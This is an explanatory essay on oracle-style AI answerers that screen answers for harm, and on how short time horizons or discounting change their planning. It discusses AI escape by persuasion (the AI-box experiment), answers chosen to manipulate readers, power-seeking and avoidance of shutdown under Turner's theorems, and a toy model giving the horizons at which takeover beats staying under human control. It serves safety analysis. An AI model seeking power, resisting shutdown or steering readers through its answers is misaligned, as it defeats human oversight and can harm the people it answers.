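# Limiting how far ahead an AI answerer looks when it judges whether an answer is dangerous

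## What is a hazard-screening answerer, and why limit how far ahead it looks?

An answerer is an AI system whose only output is answers to people's questions, so it affects the world only through the people who read them. Most of the literature calls it an oracle, or Oracle AI. Some true answers are dangerous to disclose, and the builder of an answerer may want it to withhold them or give safer versions. Hazard screening means choosing or withholding an answer according to the harm that disclosing it will probably cause.

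To screen answers in this way, a system must forecast what people will do with what they read. This is awkward because forecasting the course of the world and choosing outputs by their results is much of what makes an AI that acts in the world dangerous. One proposed compromise is to have the answerer count only the harm an answer would do over, say, the next weeks or months, and ignore any later harm. Here, "time horizon" means how far into the future the system looks, but evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, use the phrase for the length of task an AI can complete.

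### Why build a machine that only answers?

According to the *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion took place, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest the name. In the main paper on the design, *Thinking inside the box*, the Oxford researchers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) start from the possibility of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, which would have great power to steer the future by goals that its makers may have got wrong. Since nobody knew how to get the goals right, they considered restricting the machine to answering questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

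Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion piece, gives two reasons to expect it to be safer. The first is physical. A machine that can only print text lacks the many clever ways of escaping control that access to factories would give it.

The other reason concerns values. Armstrong imagines libertarians, communists, nationalists, Kantians, religious groups and others each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. Each group would have to put most of its own values into its AI, so the AIs would differ. But the groups would all agree that a safe answerer is a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong roughly measures difficulty by how much description each goal needs. Human values need far more than "answer accurately", so he estimates that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe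 answerer, though he adds that the measure need not be taken too literally. The argument matters here because hazard screening complicates it.

Armstrong did not think that a text-only channel made a powerful system safe, because its most dangerous tool would be persuasion. He cites an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a box. Yudkowsky persuaded his gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts, although the gatekeepers stood to gain ten dollars by refusing. An answerer could also provide a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off. Even one that could reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" might steer human development through what it said yes to.

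His paper therefore lists further controls to add to the box, two of which bear directly on screening. Both assume a system that works from a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that the system can prefer the higher one. The first control is a high discount rate, which makes outcomes count for less the later they come and is meant to stop the system from planning too far ahead. The second is to make the system indifferent to how its answers affect people.

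Before anyone asked an AI answerer to screen for harm, some critics already doubted that restricting it to answers removed its goals. Yudkowsky argued that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and pick one answer from an enormous number of possible ones. He thought people overlook this because answering "7:30" when somebody asks the time does not feel like pursuing a goal. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, sets this argument beside Bostrom's own view that an oracle might be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering.

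### How a true answer does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom leaves out falsehoods because the ways they do damage are obvious. Three of his types cover most of the hazardous information an answerer might reveal. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared developer can work out alone; his example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to a potent possibility that is already public, which shortens an adversary's otherwise vast search for ways to do harm.

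A blueprint is fairly easy to recognise from the text of an answer, but an attention hazard is harder to spot because every sentence in the answer may already be published. Its danger depends on who reads the answer, what they had overlooked and what they do next. A list of forbidden topics wouldn't require predicting any of this, but it would block only the topics someone had thought to include.

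This harm can happen even when the machine works correctly, since people might misuse an oracle that does exactly what its makers intended, as Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence*, according to Grace's summary. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented under her summary, imagined a narcissistic and aggressive man in charge of such an oracle. Naff saw this as a reason against the safe-seeming oracle and for giving the machine some autonomy, including "the ability to refuse a genocidal command". Refusal is the simplest form of screening, and Naff was right to call it a kind of autonomy, because the machine's output then depends on its own judgement of what would happen next.

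The people running the system can sometimes judge for themselves whether an answer is dangerous by reading it before release. But Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, where humans cannot verify that the protein will fold as the machine claims. People who cannot check whether an answer works are poorly placed to see what else it might do. Grace raises a related difficulty about machines that describe their plans in advance. The future is too big to describe in a short conversation, so the machine has to summarise, and the reviewer notices a subtle danger only if the summary draws attention to it. In both cases, the machine has to do much of the forecasting.

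### Screening, step by step

The clearest model for the procedure is "tool AI", a slightly different design proposed by Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. Tool AI would work like Google Maps, which shows the user a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a short program in an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* reproduces it. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the action with the best score. Hazard screening has the same structure, with answers in place of actions and harm included in the score.

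1. **List candidate answers.** These might be a full reply, a reply with some details left out, a vaguer one and a refusal.
2. **Predict what follows from each.** The system estimates who will read the answer, whom they will tell, what they will make of it and how others will respond.
3. **Score the harm.** Each predicted course of events gets a number for how bad it is.
4. **Choose.** The system gives the answer that does best once it has set the predicted harm against the answer's usefulness.

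In symbols, if U(a) is the usefulness of answer a, P(w | a) the probability that the world takes course w after the answer goes out, and H(w) the harm in that course, the system picks the a with the largest value of

U(a) − Σ P(w | a) · H(w),

where the sum runs over all the courses w that the system considers. Other versions are possible, such as a fixed ceiling on expected harm, but they need the same two ingredients, P and H.

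No real system lists every possible answer in the first step, just as Google Maps does not check every route. It uses a search with shortcuts, and Yudkowsky points out that the result of such a search depends on which answers it readily generates as well as on the scoring rule. Refusal also belongs on the list of candidates, because it has effects of its own. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable, and he gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

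The third step brings back the problem Armstrong had hoped to avoid, because his quarrelling groups could agree on "answers accurately" but would not agree on H. In Bostrom's example, the police learn where a criminal is hiding. The information harms the criminal, and most people would count that as a good thing. Somebody has to write such judgements into the score or train the system to make them.

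In an invented example, an engineer at a waterworks asks why a certain make of valve keeps failing. The full explanation would expose a flaw that an attacker could use to open the same valve in thousands of other towns. A partial reply would tell the engineer which part to replace. The system predicts that misuse of the full explanation would lead to only petty vandalism in the first year, but it predicts a 1 per cent chance of an attack in the third year, with harm of 800 on its scale. The expected later harm is 1 per cent of 800, or 8.

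| Answer | Usefulness | Expected harm, first year | Expected harm, later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Which part to replace | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Refusal (the valve goes on failing) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The system tells the engineer which part to replace. To choose that answer, it had to model the spread of a document, strangers' motives, and the state of other towns' waterworks three years later, and then rank the possible futures by how good they were.

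This is planning, as when a chess program lists moves, predicts the replies, rates the positions and plays the best move. A screening answerer differs from a machine that acts in the world only in that its moves are text. If an answerer is scored only on accuracy, its score on a question about the boiling point of ethanol depends on a fact about ethanol, not on what the reader does afterwards. Once the score depends on the reader's response, the answer becomes a way to bring about some outcomes and avoid others.

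Yudkowsky's reply illustrates where this can lead with an example from a commenter. Somebody asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and close, because it predicts that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which its scoring rule counts as eliminating the disease at no cost. The example involves the same second and third steps, although it isn't about withholding dangerous knowledge and a sensible harm score would penalise the outcome heavily. It shows that a machine which chooses words by their predicted effect on the reader will exploit whatever its score leaves out.

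Screening also rules out one of Armstrong's two extra controls, which is to make the answerer indifferent to how its answers affect people. An indifferent answerer has no basis for judging whether an answer is dangerous. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on the different designs that the word "oracle" can cover, describes a system blind to the impact of its own predictions as ideal for safety. But a screening answerer has to see at least some of that impact.

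### Looking only a short way ahead

Armstrong's other control, the discount rate, can still be used alongside screening, and the proposal to count only near-term effects is similar to it. He suggested discounting for answerers in general and did not tie it to judging whether answers are dangerous, but the same reasoning applies there.

If an answerer scores harm over the next fifty years, its score depends on much more than the question at hand. Who will consult the system in ten years, whether its operators will keep it running, and which government will trust it all matter, because by the system's own estimate its future answers prevent harm. An answer that leaves readers slightly more dependent on the system can therefore score better than an otherwise equally good one, even though nobody designed the system to want influence. Influence, resources and protection from shutdown help with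 almost any long-run aim, so writers on AI risk expect capable planners to seek them, a tendency known as power-seeking. If the same system counts only the harm of the next month, most of the benefit of that dependence comes too late to affect the score.

A "near-term" limit could mean that the system stops forecasting at a set date, forecasts past it but ignores later harms, or gives later harms less weight. The limit might come from a written rule or from training. Either way, it depends on the system measuring time as its makers do. Armstrong calls a machine that can freely redefine its own chronology a security risk, and a one-month rule does little to constrain a system that can change what it counts as a month.

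The first thing to find out is whether the limit makes the system less of an agent. The procedure above keeps all four of its steps under a one-month limit, so the answerer still plans, but over a shorter period. The dangerous kinds of plan might need years to succeed, in which case the limit excludes them. But a month might be long enough for some of them, or a system trained to look a month ahead might end up looking further.

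The limit also makes the answerer miss harms that come after the cutoff. In the waterworks case, an answerer that looks only one year ahead leaves out the 8 points of later harm. The full explanation then scores 9 against 7 for the partial one, so the engineer receives a description of the flaw, even though there is still a 1 per cent chance of an attack in the third year. Bostrom's bomb is the same kind of case on a larger scale. Years passed between the discovery of fission and the first weapon, so screening only one year ahead in 1938 would have given little reason to withhold the physics.

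## What exactly would be limited, and how would that change the answers given?

A one-year limit can apply to an answerer's forecast, its scoring of harm or its training. A builder could instead limit the number of causes and effects that the system follows, regardless of how long they take. These limits can lead to different answers.

### Where the limit goes

The forecast horizon is how far into the future the answerer runs its model of the world. With a one-year forecast horizon, the answerer in the waterworks example computes nothing about the third year. The scoring horizon is the date after which predicted harms no longer count. An answerer with a ten-year forecast horizon and a one-year scoring horizon would predict the third-year attack but would not count its harm.

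If the score counts only harms within the year, either limit lets the full explanation through, but the answerer with the long forecast still predicts the attack. Its operators could ask for that prediction and act on it, and another part of the system might also use it. A builder who hopes the machine will never reason about the world's long-term future therefore needs a short forecast horizon, because a short scoring horizon leaves that reasoning in place.

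There is also an engineering reason to shorten the forecast. *POMRL* (2022) studies agents that plan with a model learned from limited experience. When data is scarce, such an agent can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one its designers judge it by. The best planning horizon grows as the agent gathers more data.

The training horizon is the longest delay between a step and a reward that still affects what the system learns from that step. Suppose trainers rate every answer within an hour. No reward has then depended on what happened the following year, although the system may still have learned from its training text to forecast decades ahead. The trainers could also base their one-hour rating on an expert panel's estimate of the harm over fifty years. The training horizon would then be an hour, but the scoring horizon would be close to fifty years, so knowing how soon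 a system was rewarded does not settle how far ahead it looks. Whether training can keep a system short-sighted is a separate problem.

A cap on causal steps would limit how many links in a chain of events the system considers. An answer might teach a reader something, the reader might build a device, and a neighbour might copy it, but the system would stop after, say, two links. This is different from a time limit. A farmer who takes advice about a pesticide may poison the groundwater thirty years later, in only a couple of links, while a rumour can pass through a thousand people and empty a bank by the evening. With a two-link cap, the system would consider the poisoned groundwater but not the bank run. With a one-year limit, it would consider only the bank run. The effect of the cap also depends on how finely the model divides up events, since "the reader builds a device" could be one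 link or fifty.

A cap of zero links gives a design that Holtman (2021) describes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. This oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, so it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Holtman draws an AI's model of the world as boxes joined by arrows, with an arrow for each influence, and shows that an agent has no incentive to control anything that isn't on a path from its choices to its score. Deleting arrows therefore removes incentives, but an oracle with no arrows running through its readers doesn't take into account how its answers affect them, so it can't screen for hazards.

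### Cut-offs and discounts

Let U(a) be the usefulness of answer a, as before, and let h_t(a) be the harm that the system expects in year t if it gives that answer. The simplest rule adds up the harm for N years and then stops:

S_N(a) = U(a) − [h_1(a) + h_2(a) + … + h_N(a)]

The other common rule never stops, but multiplies each harm by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every year of delay:

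S_γ(a) = U(a) − [γ·h_1(a) + γ²·h_2(a) + γ³·h_3(a) + …]

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a cut-off and a discount as two cases of one idea, a list of weights for future steps. With a cut-off, the weights fall to zero at a certain step, while with a discount they shrink steadily without reaching zero. A builder can use both at once.

Engineers usually describe a discount by its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). If a harm of 1 unit a year starts now and never ends, its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The system therefore gives this endless harm the same weight as an undiscounted harm of 1 unit a year that lasts 1/(1−γ) years. That is 10 years when γ = 0.9 a year and 20 years when γ = 0.95.

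How far ahead a given γ looks depends on the length of each step. In *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026), a γ of 0.99 for daily decisions gives 100 trading days and a γ of 0.95 for weekly decisions gives 20 weeks, which is the same length of time. If a step is one exchange with a user, a γ of 0.99 covers about a hundred exchanges, and how long that takes depends on how busy the system is.

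A system with an effective horizon of ten years (γ = 0.9) still counts harms that come later than that. It gives a harm ten years away 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A stricter measure of the horizon is the number of years that covers nearly all of the total weight. With γ = 0.9, covering 95 per cent takes 29 years.

The discount also helps determine how long the forecast must be. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), which uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity, describes an earlier result that an agent with a discount need only plan a finite distance ahead to do almost as well as possible. That distance depends on how much harm a single year could hold. If the most is 60 points, an answerer with γ = 0.9 would have to forecast 60 years to be sure of leaving out less than one point of discounted harm. So a builder who chooses a "ten-year"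 discount to avoid long-range forecasting may need a sixty-year forecast to apply it properly. If there is no upper limit on a year's harm, no finite forecast gives that assurance.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a chemist asks for a cheaper way to purify a certain material. The numbers in this example are invented and already account for probability. Answer A gives the complete method and has a usefulness of 10. The system estimates the harm from this answer at 0 in year 3, 2 in year 10 from accidents, and 60 in year 25, when the equipment has become cheap enough for small groups to misuse. Answer B explains only how to adjust the chemist's own plant. It has a usefulness of 6 and an expected harm of 1 in each of those years. Declining to answer scores 0.

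| Rule | A | B | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at year 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | A |
| Cut-off at year 15 | 8 | 4 | 0 | A |
| Cut-off at year 40 | −52 | 3 | 0 | B |
| γ = 0.9 a year | 5.0 | 4.85 | 0 | A |
| γ = 0.95 a year | −7.8 | 4.3 | 0 | B |

A careful builder might test a five-year limit by extending it to fifteen years. In this example the result would be reassuring, because A's lead only shrinks from 5 points to 4, but nothing in those fifteen years gives any sign of what happens in year 25.

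The two discounted rows differ by 0.05 in γ. The chosen answer changes at a γ of about 0.901, so a builder who picked 0.9 because it is a round number would have determined the answer by accident. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges this kind of arbitrariness.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a mathematical description of an ideal general-purpose agent and calls the choice of horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. One alternative it considers is a horizon that grows with the agent's age, so that nobody has to pick a number. An answerer limited this way would automatically look further ahead as it got older.

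Cut-offs and discounts also treat very large harms differently. With γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 years, yet the harm in year 25 still takes 16.6 points off A, enough to make it lose. With a hard cut-off at year 20, A would win by 8 to 4. If the harm in year 25 were 600 instead of 60, A would fall to about −34 even with γ = 0.9, while a fifteen-year cut-off would still give it 8. A discount can therefore still rule out an answer that leads to a large enough distant catastrophe, while a cut-off ignores all harm after its last year.

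In the example, all the usefulness arrives at once. When benefits also take time, lengthening the horizon can make the choice worse before making it better. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with an agent choosing between two branches. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, with a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². The agent avoids that branch when γ is very small or very large and takes it when γ is in between, because it then gives real weight to the gain and much less to the loss that follows. The same thing would happen with an answer that becomes useful in year 2 and harmful in year 10. An answerer would have no reason to offer it under a one-year limit, would offer it under a five-year limit, and would have a reason to withhold it under a fifteen-year limit.

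### A planner that looks N steps ahead and never stops

Holtman's short time horizon agent is the clearest formal version of a hard limit. Holtman distinguishes the learning world, where the agent acts, from the planning world, a model the agent builds from what it has learned. At each step the agent builds a new planning world that starts from the present situation and ends after N steps. It works out which course of action earns the most reward there, takes the first action in the real world, and then repeats the process. The planning world is deliberately inaccurate, since the real world continues after step N. The agent can keep acting indefinitely even though each plan is short.

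One of the three safety benefits he claims is that the agent will never start a long-term plan to invest in new capabilities that become useful only after more than N steps, which makes its behaviour easier for people to oversee. This follows from the definition, but the agent can still invest in capabilities that are slightly useful within N steps and enormously useful afterwards. Since it replans at every step, it could keep making such investments for decades.

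Another benefit is that mistakes in the reward function about far-future events have no immediate effect on safety. The builders of a hazard-screening answerer would not have to agree on how to score the state of the world in fifty years. The drawback is that the limit removes good judgements about year 25 along with the bad ones.

Holtman also argues that people could exploit the machine's short-sightedness in an all-out fight with it, by preparing something that matures after step N. But anyone who learns N can exploit the same weakness. An attacker could ask an answerer for knowledge that takes more than N steps to become dangerous.

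Because each new plan starts from the present, the limit moves forward with the calendar, which can make the answerer's choices inconsistent over time. A harm sixteen years away doesn't count under a fifteen-year limit, but next year it will, and the answerer might then accept some loss to undo an answer it had given willingly. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* reports that every sliding scheme of weights has this problem unless the weights shrink by a constant factor, as they do with γ. Under a constant factor, the relative weight of two harms stays the same as both get closer. The paper also reports that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one.

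### An estimate at the cut-off brings the long run back

A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and estimates how good the final position is. An answerer could do the same by adding an estimate D of the harm still to come, given the state of the world in year N:

S(a) = U(a) − [h_1(a) + … + h_N(a)] − D(state in year N after a)

In the chemist's case, with a cut-off at year 15, an accurate D would be 60 after answer A and 1 after answer B. A then scores 8 − 60 = −52 and B scores 4 − 1 = 3, the same as with the forty-year cut-off. The forecast still ends at year 15, but the scoring horizon is now unlimited.

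D can be estimated without a detailed forecast. A chess program can score being a queen ahead as a likely win without working out the winning moves, and an answerer might learn that it is usually bad when many people hold a certain method. This makes D attractive for detecting slow dangers. But an accurate D would also count the later harm that the answerer would prevent by staying trusted and running. That would restore the answerer's incentive to gain power and defeat much of the limit's purpose.

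In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, adding such an estimate is normal good practice. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes treating an artificial time limit as the real end of the task as a common mistake. It calculates the value of a situation as the reward up to the limit plus the estimated value of the last state. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested this on simulated walking robots, whose training runs stop after a set number of steps, and found significant improvements, particularly for the two robots that reached the time limit most readily. So a builder who wants a real cut-off must leave out the estimate, even though it usually improves performance, and check that nobody has added it.

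### Why a cut-off rewards delay

If answer A is changed only so that the accidents come in year 16 instead of year 10, its total harm and usefulness stay the same. Under a fifteen-year cut-off, the new version scores 10 and the original scores 8. The answerer therefore prefers the new version, although nobody is better off as measured by the harm figures.

The delayed harm could even be larger. A reply with a usefulness of 9 and a harm of 200 in year 16 scores 9, which also beats the original. An answerer that searches well would find such replies without intending to deceive. One might, for instance, leave out a detail that other people will need six years to work out. Delay can be useful if somebody spends the time building a defence, but the cut-off gives the same credit when nobody does. A discount rewards delay less. With γ = 0.9, moving the accidents from year 10 to year 16 gains A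 about 0.3 points instead of 2.

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this problem in chess programs the horizon effect and traced it to the way they stop searching and evaluate the position they have reached. *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Berliner's thesis, gives an example. White's bishop is in trouble because if it retreats, Black will push a pawn and trap it. The program searches three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and detects the loss. It then finds that it can first advance a pawn of its own, which Black does best to capture, and retreat the bishop afterwards. The search ends before Black's pawn push, so the bishop appears safe.

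In the real game White has thrown away a pawn and the bishop is still doomed. On the next turn the program would probably give up a rook for a bishop to put off losing its own bishop again. Berliner had seen programs carry on like this for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain because a larger one is beyond its search limit. In one of his positions, White can trade an advanced pawn for a knight immediately, or play two quiet bishop moves first and then turn the pawn into a queen. A program that searches three moves ahead trades the pawn. Similarly, an answerer that counts usefulness only over the next month would explain the valve's flaw today, even if waiting until the other towns had replaced their valves would be just as helpful and much safer.

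Greenblatt's 1967 chess program partly remedied the horizon effect by searching its preferred line two moves further to check that the advantage was still there. That catches a threat one move away but can miss slower ones, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon could not cure the problem. His own remedy was to drop the fixed depth and keep searching until the position was quiet. An answerer built this way would look a short way ahead on harmless questions and a long way ahead whenever something dangerous was still under way, so it would reason longest about the cases that worried people. In 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an "unresolved defect" of chess programs, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

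Work on side effects has run into a related difficulty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to do a task without breaking things along the way. They penalize the agent for the difference between the world after its latest action and the world as it would be had it done nothing at that step. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact right afterwards, so there is no penalty. There is also no penalty when the vase reaches the end of the belt and smashes, because it was already on the belt and would have smashed even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

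Krakovna and colleagues solve this by running both worlds forward with the agent inactive and comparing them at every later step, discounting the more distant ones. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later step, which is simpler but misses whatever happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties only in tiny grid worlds, where the future is easy to simulate. An answerer would instead have to forecast what people will do, which is the difficult part.

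The vase example shows what happens to a delayed harm when the limit moves with the calendar. When the chemist asks, the year-16 harm is outside the limit and doesn't count. A year later it is inside, but the answer has already been given, so the harm will follow whatever the system says next. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate doesn't change which one is chosen, so the harm never affects a decision. The exception is when a later answer could postpone the harm again, which puts the answerer in the same position as the program that sacrifices a pawn and then a rook.

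### Losses that nobody can charge

A cut-off makes the answerer ignore harms that come after it. Some agents also ignore the part of a loss that exceeds what they have left, because nobody can make them cover it. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents with a budget that grows with gains and shrinks with losses. The process stops when the budget reaches zero, so an agent with 10 left that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10.

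Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, deeply detailed one.

| Reply | Possible results | True expected value | Value to an agent with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
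| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant counts the −100 that the person may suffer as only −10. It therefore chooses the extreme answer, although the moderate answer has a higher expected value.

The limited budget, rather than the short horizon, makes this distortion possible. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that for any horizon, however short, an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the best expected reward. On the figures in their example, the assistant with one round left switches to the moderate answer once its budget passes 50.

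The horizon matters when the budget is small. An agent with many rounds left has a lot to lose from an early end, so it is cautious, sometimes too cautious, while one near its last round has nothing to protect and becomes risk-seeking. In one calculation, the agent stops taking the risky action only once the horizon reaches a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A short horizon therefore removes a reason for caution that would help offset the risk-seeking caused by a small budget.

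They also find that making the penalty for the bad outcome larger doesn't help, because the agent never bears the excess. The designer has to make some other action more rewarding instead. Increasing a harm that falls after a date limit also has no effect. Under a fifteen-year cut-off, raising A's harm in year 25 from 60 to 60,000 leaves its score at 8.

The researchers also tried a simple version on language models, with a starting budget of one dollar. A silver coin always pays one dollar, and a golden coin wins or loses ten dollars with equal probability. With ten rounds to play, all five models chose silver first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when prompted to take as long as they needed, and silver when prompted to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver.

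Gold is the better first choice in the three-round game, so the models that calculated most carefully were the ones that took the gamble. This is thin evidence, though, and the researchers say they did not intend it as a statistical result. They kept the budget at one dollar throughout, so the test can't separate the effect of the budget from that of the horizon. Gemini's reasoning was also uneven. In the three-round game it took into account that the player can't lose more than it has, but in the ten-round game it left this out and still reached the right choice.

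An answerer has this kind of budget only if its builders give it one, which they could do by accident. If its harm scale stopped at 10, it would rate the extreme answer at 9 and the moderate one at 8, and looking further ahead would not correct that.

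## Does a short horizon make the answerer less of an agent?

"Less of an agent" could mean that the answerer plans fewer moves ahead. It could mean that it has weaker incentives to influence the world, because money, trust or protection from shutdown would add less to its score. Or it could mean that it doesn't choose by consequences at all, and would give the same answer whatever it expected to follow. A cut-off can make planning shallower and incentives weaker, but it can't stop the answerer from choosing by consequences unless it also stops it from screening answers for danger.

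A shorter horizon leaves an answerer with fewer plans to compare. If the answerer weighs ten possible replies at each exchange, it has a thousand plans over three exchanges and a trillion over twelve. A shorter horizon also weakens the incentive to gain trust and resources, because their benefits tend to come late.

An answerer with a short horizon still chooses answers by their consequences, and it still steers away from harms that fall within that horizon. In the waterworks example, under a one-year limit, the full explanation scored 9 and the partial one 7. If the system raises its estimate of the first-year harm from 1 to 5, the full explanation's score falls to 5 and the answerer gives the partial one instead.

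The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, count a system as having a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. By that test, an answerer with a one-month limit has the goal of keeping harm low during that month. So it can't be the blind system described as ideal in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, and the case for a short horizon must rest on incentives.

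### Far-sightedness and power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI will seek power in dangerous ways only if it cares about what happens over a long enough time, because gaining control over people takes effort and risk before it brings any benefit.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the connection between goals and power mathematically. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by γ. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. The philosopher David Thorstad clearly explains the results before criticising them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

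Turner and colleagues consider every allowed way of shuffling an assignment of rewards among states. They prove that, for any assignment, at least as many shuffles give more power to a state with more options as to one with fewer. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options is the best choice at least as often as moving towards the smaller set. In their model a shut-down agent can only stay shut down, so avoiding shutdown is the best choice under most shuffles.

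Both theorems hold for every γ below 1, but far-sightedness still matters, as a small invented example shows. An agent can either shut down for good or enter the front of a room, where it can stay or move to the back and stay there. The three states (shutdown, front and back) get the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in each of the six possible orders.

With γ below 0.5, entering the room is better in three orders and shutting down is better in the other three. With γ above 0.5, entering is better in four. The extra case is the one where the front has reward 1, shutdown has 2 and the back has 3, so the agent must spend one step in the worst state to reach the best. If the room had nine states, all one step from the entrance, an agent with γ close to 1 would avoid shutdown in nine orders out of ten, while an agent with γ close to 0 would avoid it in only half. The theorems show only that avoiding shutdown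 is better in at least as many orders as shutting down. A tie satisfies that condition, so the theorems are compatible with a short-sighted agent that has no tendency to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment. This is the part of their work that would worry someone building an answerer.

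Thorstad thinks the theorems support much less than people take from them, because avoiding shutdown is very different from seeking permanent control over humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

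He also shows that much depends on how a modeller draws the diagram. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most shuffles now favour Dreamland over the rest of the world. Perhaps builders could then solve the problem by telling their systems about Dreamland. Or a sophisticated agent might recognise that these states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

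Thorstad's last objection is that shuffles are weak evidence about a system that people have trained. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One can swap the numbers on paper, but that doesn't show he could easily have grown up with them swapped. Nor is he more likely to commit a crime because there are many others he might have committed.

These objections show that the theorems should not be read as a forecast of what trained systems will do. His case that trained systems will have decent values is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no, but a refusal in conversation is little evidence of how a system with real opportunities would act.

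If Thorstad is right, a short horizon adds less safety than its advocates suppose, because long-horizon systems would not usually seek dangerous amounts of power anyway. A builder who can't tell whether a system has good values might still want the limit as a safeguard. How much protection it gives depends on how short it is.

### How short would the horizon have to be?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov 2026), a single-author preprint, presents a simple model of a system that earns a reward of 1 at every step it runs. At each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that people shut it down for good. The system can take over at any point. Takeover always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but the system loses that step's reward and incurs a further penalty C.

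The expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.99γ) for a system that stays under human control and γ/(1−γ) − C for one that takes over immediately, where C is the cost of taking over. When C is zero, takeover becomes the better choice once γ passes about 0.91, which is an effective horizon of 11 steps. When γ is 0.99, takeover is better as long as it costs less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward.

The same model works with a hard cut-off after N steps, although Saklakov does not calculate this case. Staying under control is then worth (1 − 0.99^N)/0.01, and takeover is worth N − 1 − C.

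| Horizon in steps | Staying under control | Takeover at no cost | Takeover at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13.13 | 13 | −17 |
| 15 | 13.99 | 14 | −16 |
| 90 | 59.53 | 89 | 59 |
| 91 | 59.93 | 90 | 60 |

With no added penalty, takeover becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 15 steps, when the expected loss from shutdown exceeds the one step of reward that takeover uses up. With a penalty of 30, it becomes worthwhile at 91 steps.

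The model assumes that takeover always succeeds, which makes these thresholds too low for an answerer, since it can only act through text. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and a failure leads to shutdown. The threshold then rises from 15 steps to 162, even with C at zero. The model also leaves out anything the system might gain from power besides its own survival, which could make the thresholds too high.

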